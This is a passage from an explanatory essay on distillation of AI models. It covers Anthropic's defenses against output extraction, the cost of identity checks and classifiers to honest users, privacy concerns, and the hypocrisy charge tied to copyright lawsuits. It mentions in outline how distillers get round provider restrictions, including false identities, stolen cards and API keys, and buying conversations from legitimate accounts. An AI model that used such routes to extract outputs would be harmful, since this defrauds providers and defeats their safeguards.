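Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims much greater success than Uren predicted, but the 90% to 99% reduction it estimates is in the extraction of reasoning. Resellers can still save the answers and summaries that customers see, and Tom's Hardware points out that it is hard to stop people from buying conversations from legitimate accounts. Uren could be right that the trade will survive, even if Anthropic has made its most valuable material much harder to obtain.

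### The burden on legitimate users

Toner told senators that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use, and that their attempts at prevention have had mixed success. An identity check may take an established company a few minutes, but a student without a passport may fail it, and a small start-up may lose a customer while it waits for a higher limit.

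Companies with permission to distil may face the same obstacles. CNAS (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools and that the image company Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium model into smaller ones. A customer using an authorised tool may need a very large number of responses, as a distillation campaign does.

These measures also reduce privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relayed one user's observation that Anthropic seemed to be announcing how easily it could identify its users. More verification would give providers more documents to protect, and if one provider wrongly suspected someone, sharing indicators could lead other providers to suspect them too.

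Anthropic and OpenAI do not apply their heaviest checks to every customer. Anthropic asks for identification after signs of abuse, and OpenAI's strictest conditions apply to a specialised programme. But the low false positive rate that Anthropic claims for its classifier does not cover honest customers who fail an identity check or abandon it. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help them more than a low average error rate.

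### Companies that trained on other people's work

Critics have also asked why the government should protect AI companies that trained their own models without asking permission. Besides Anthropic's settlement, which covered more than seven million pirated books, Computer Weekly lists a $3 billion lawsuit by music publishers against the company and a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI in New York.

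Anthropic argues that training on copyrighted work is fair use because it analyses statistical relationships between words and does not stop authors selling their work. It has also argued that it could not license enough material for a model like Claude at any price. In 2025, a US judge accepted that training on books was fair use but did not excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in its library.

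The fair use argument is awkward for Anthropic, which objects when others learn from its models' outputs. A Chinese lab could equally say that its training analyses statistical relationships in Claude's answers. Anthropic has a better case against false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys, which harm people whatever the law says about training. It can also point out that distillers use the answers to build direct competitors, although authors make a similar complaint about AI companies.

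Common industry practices weaken the idea that distillation is wrong in itself. Interconnects calls distillation through closed APIs a long-standing "grey area" and says that the Olmo models were distilled partly from closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight ones. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, so this is not equivalent to evading Anthropic's restrictions.

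The charge of hypocrisy may also have delayed public knowledge of distillation. *Distilling the arguments down* reports that the backlash in early 2025 was so strong that the companies backed away from complaining in public. That could be one reason OpenAI took almost 13 months to set out its accusations against DeepSeek.
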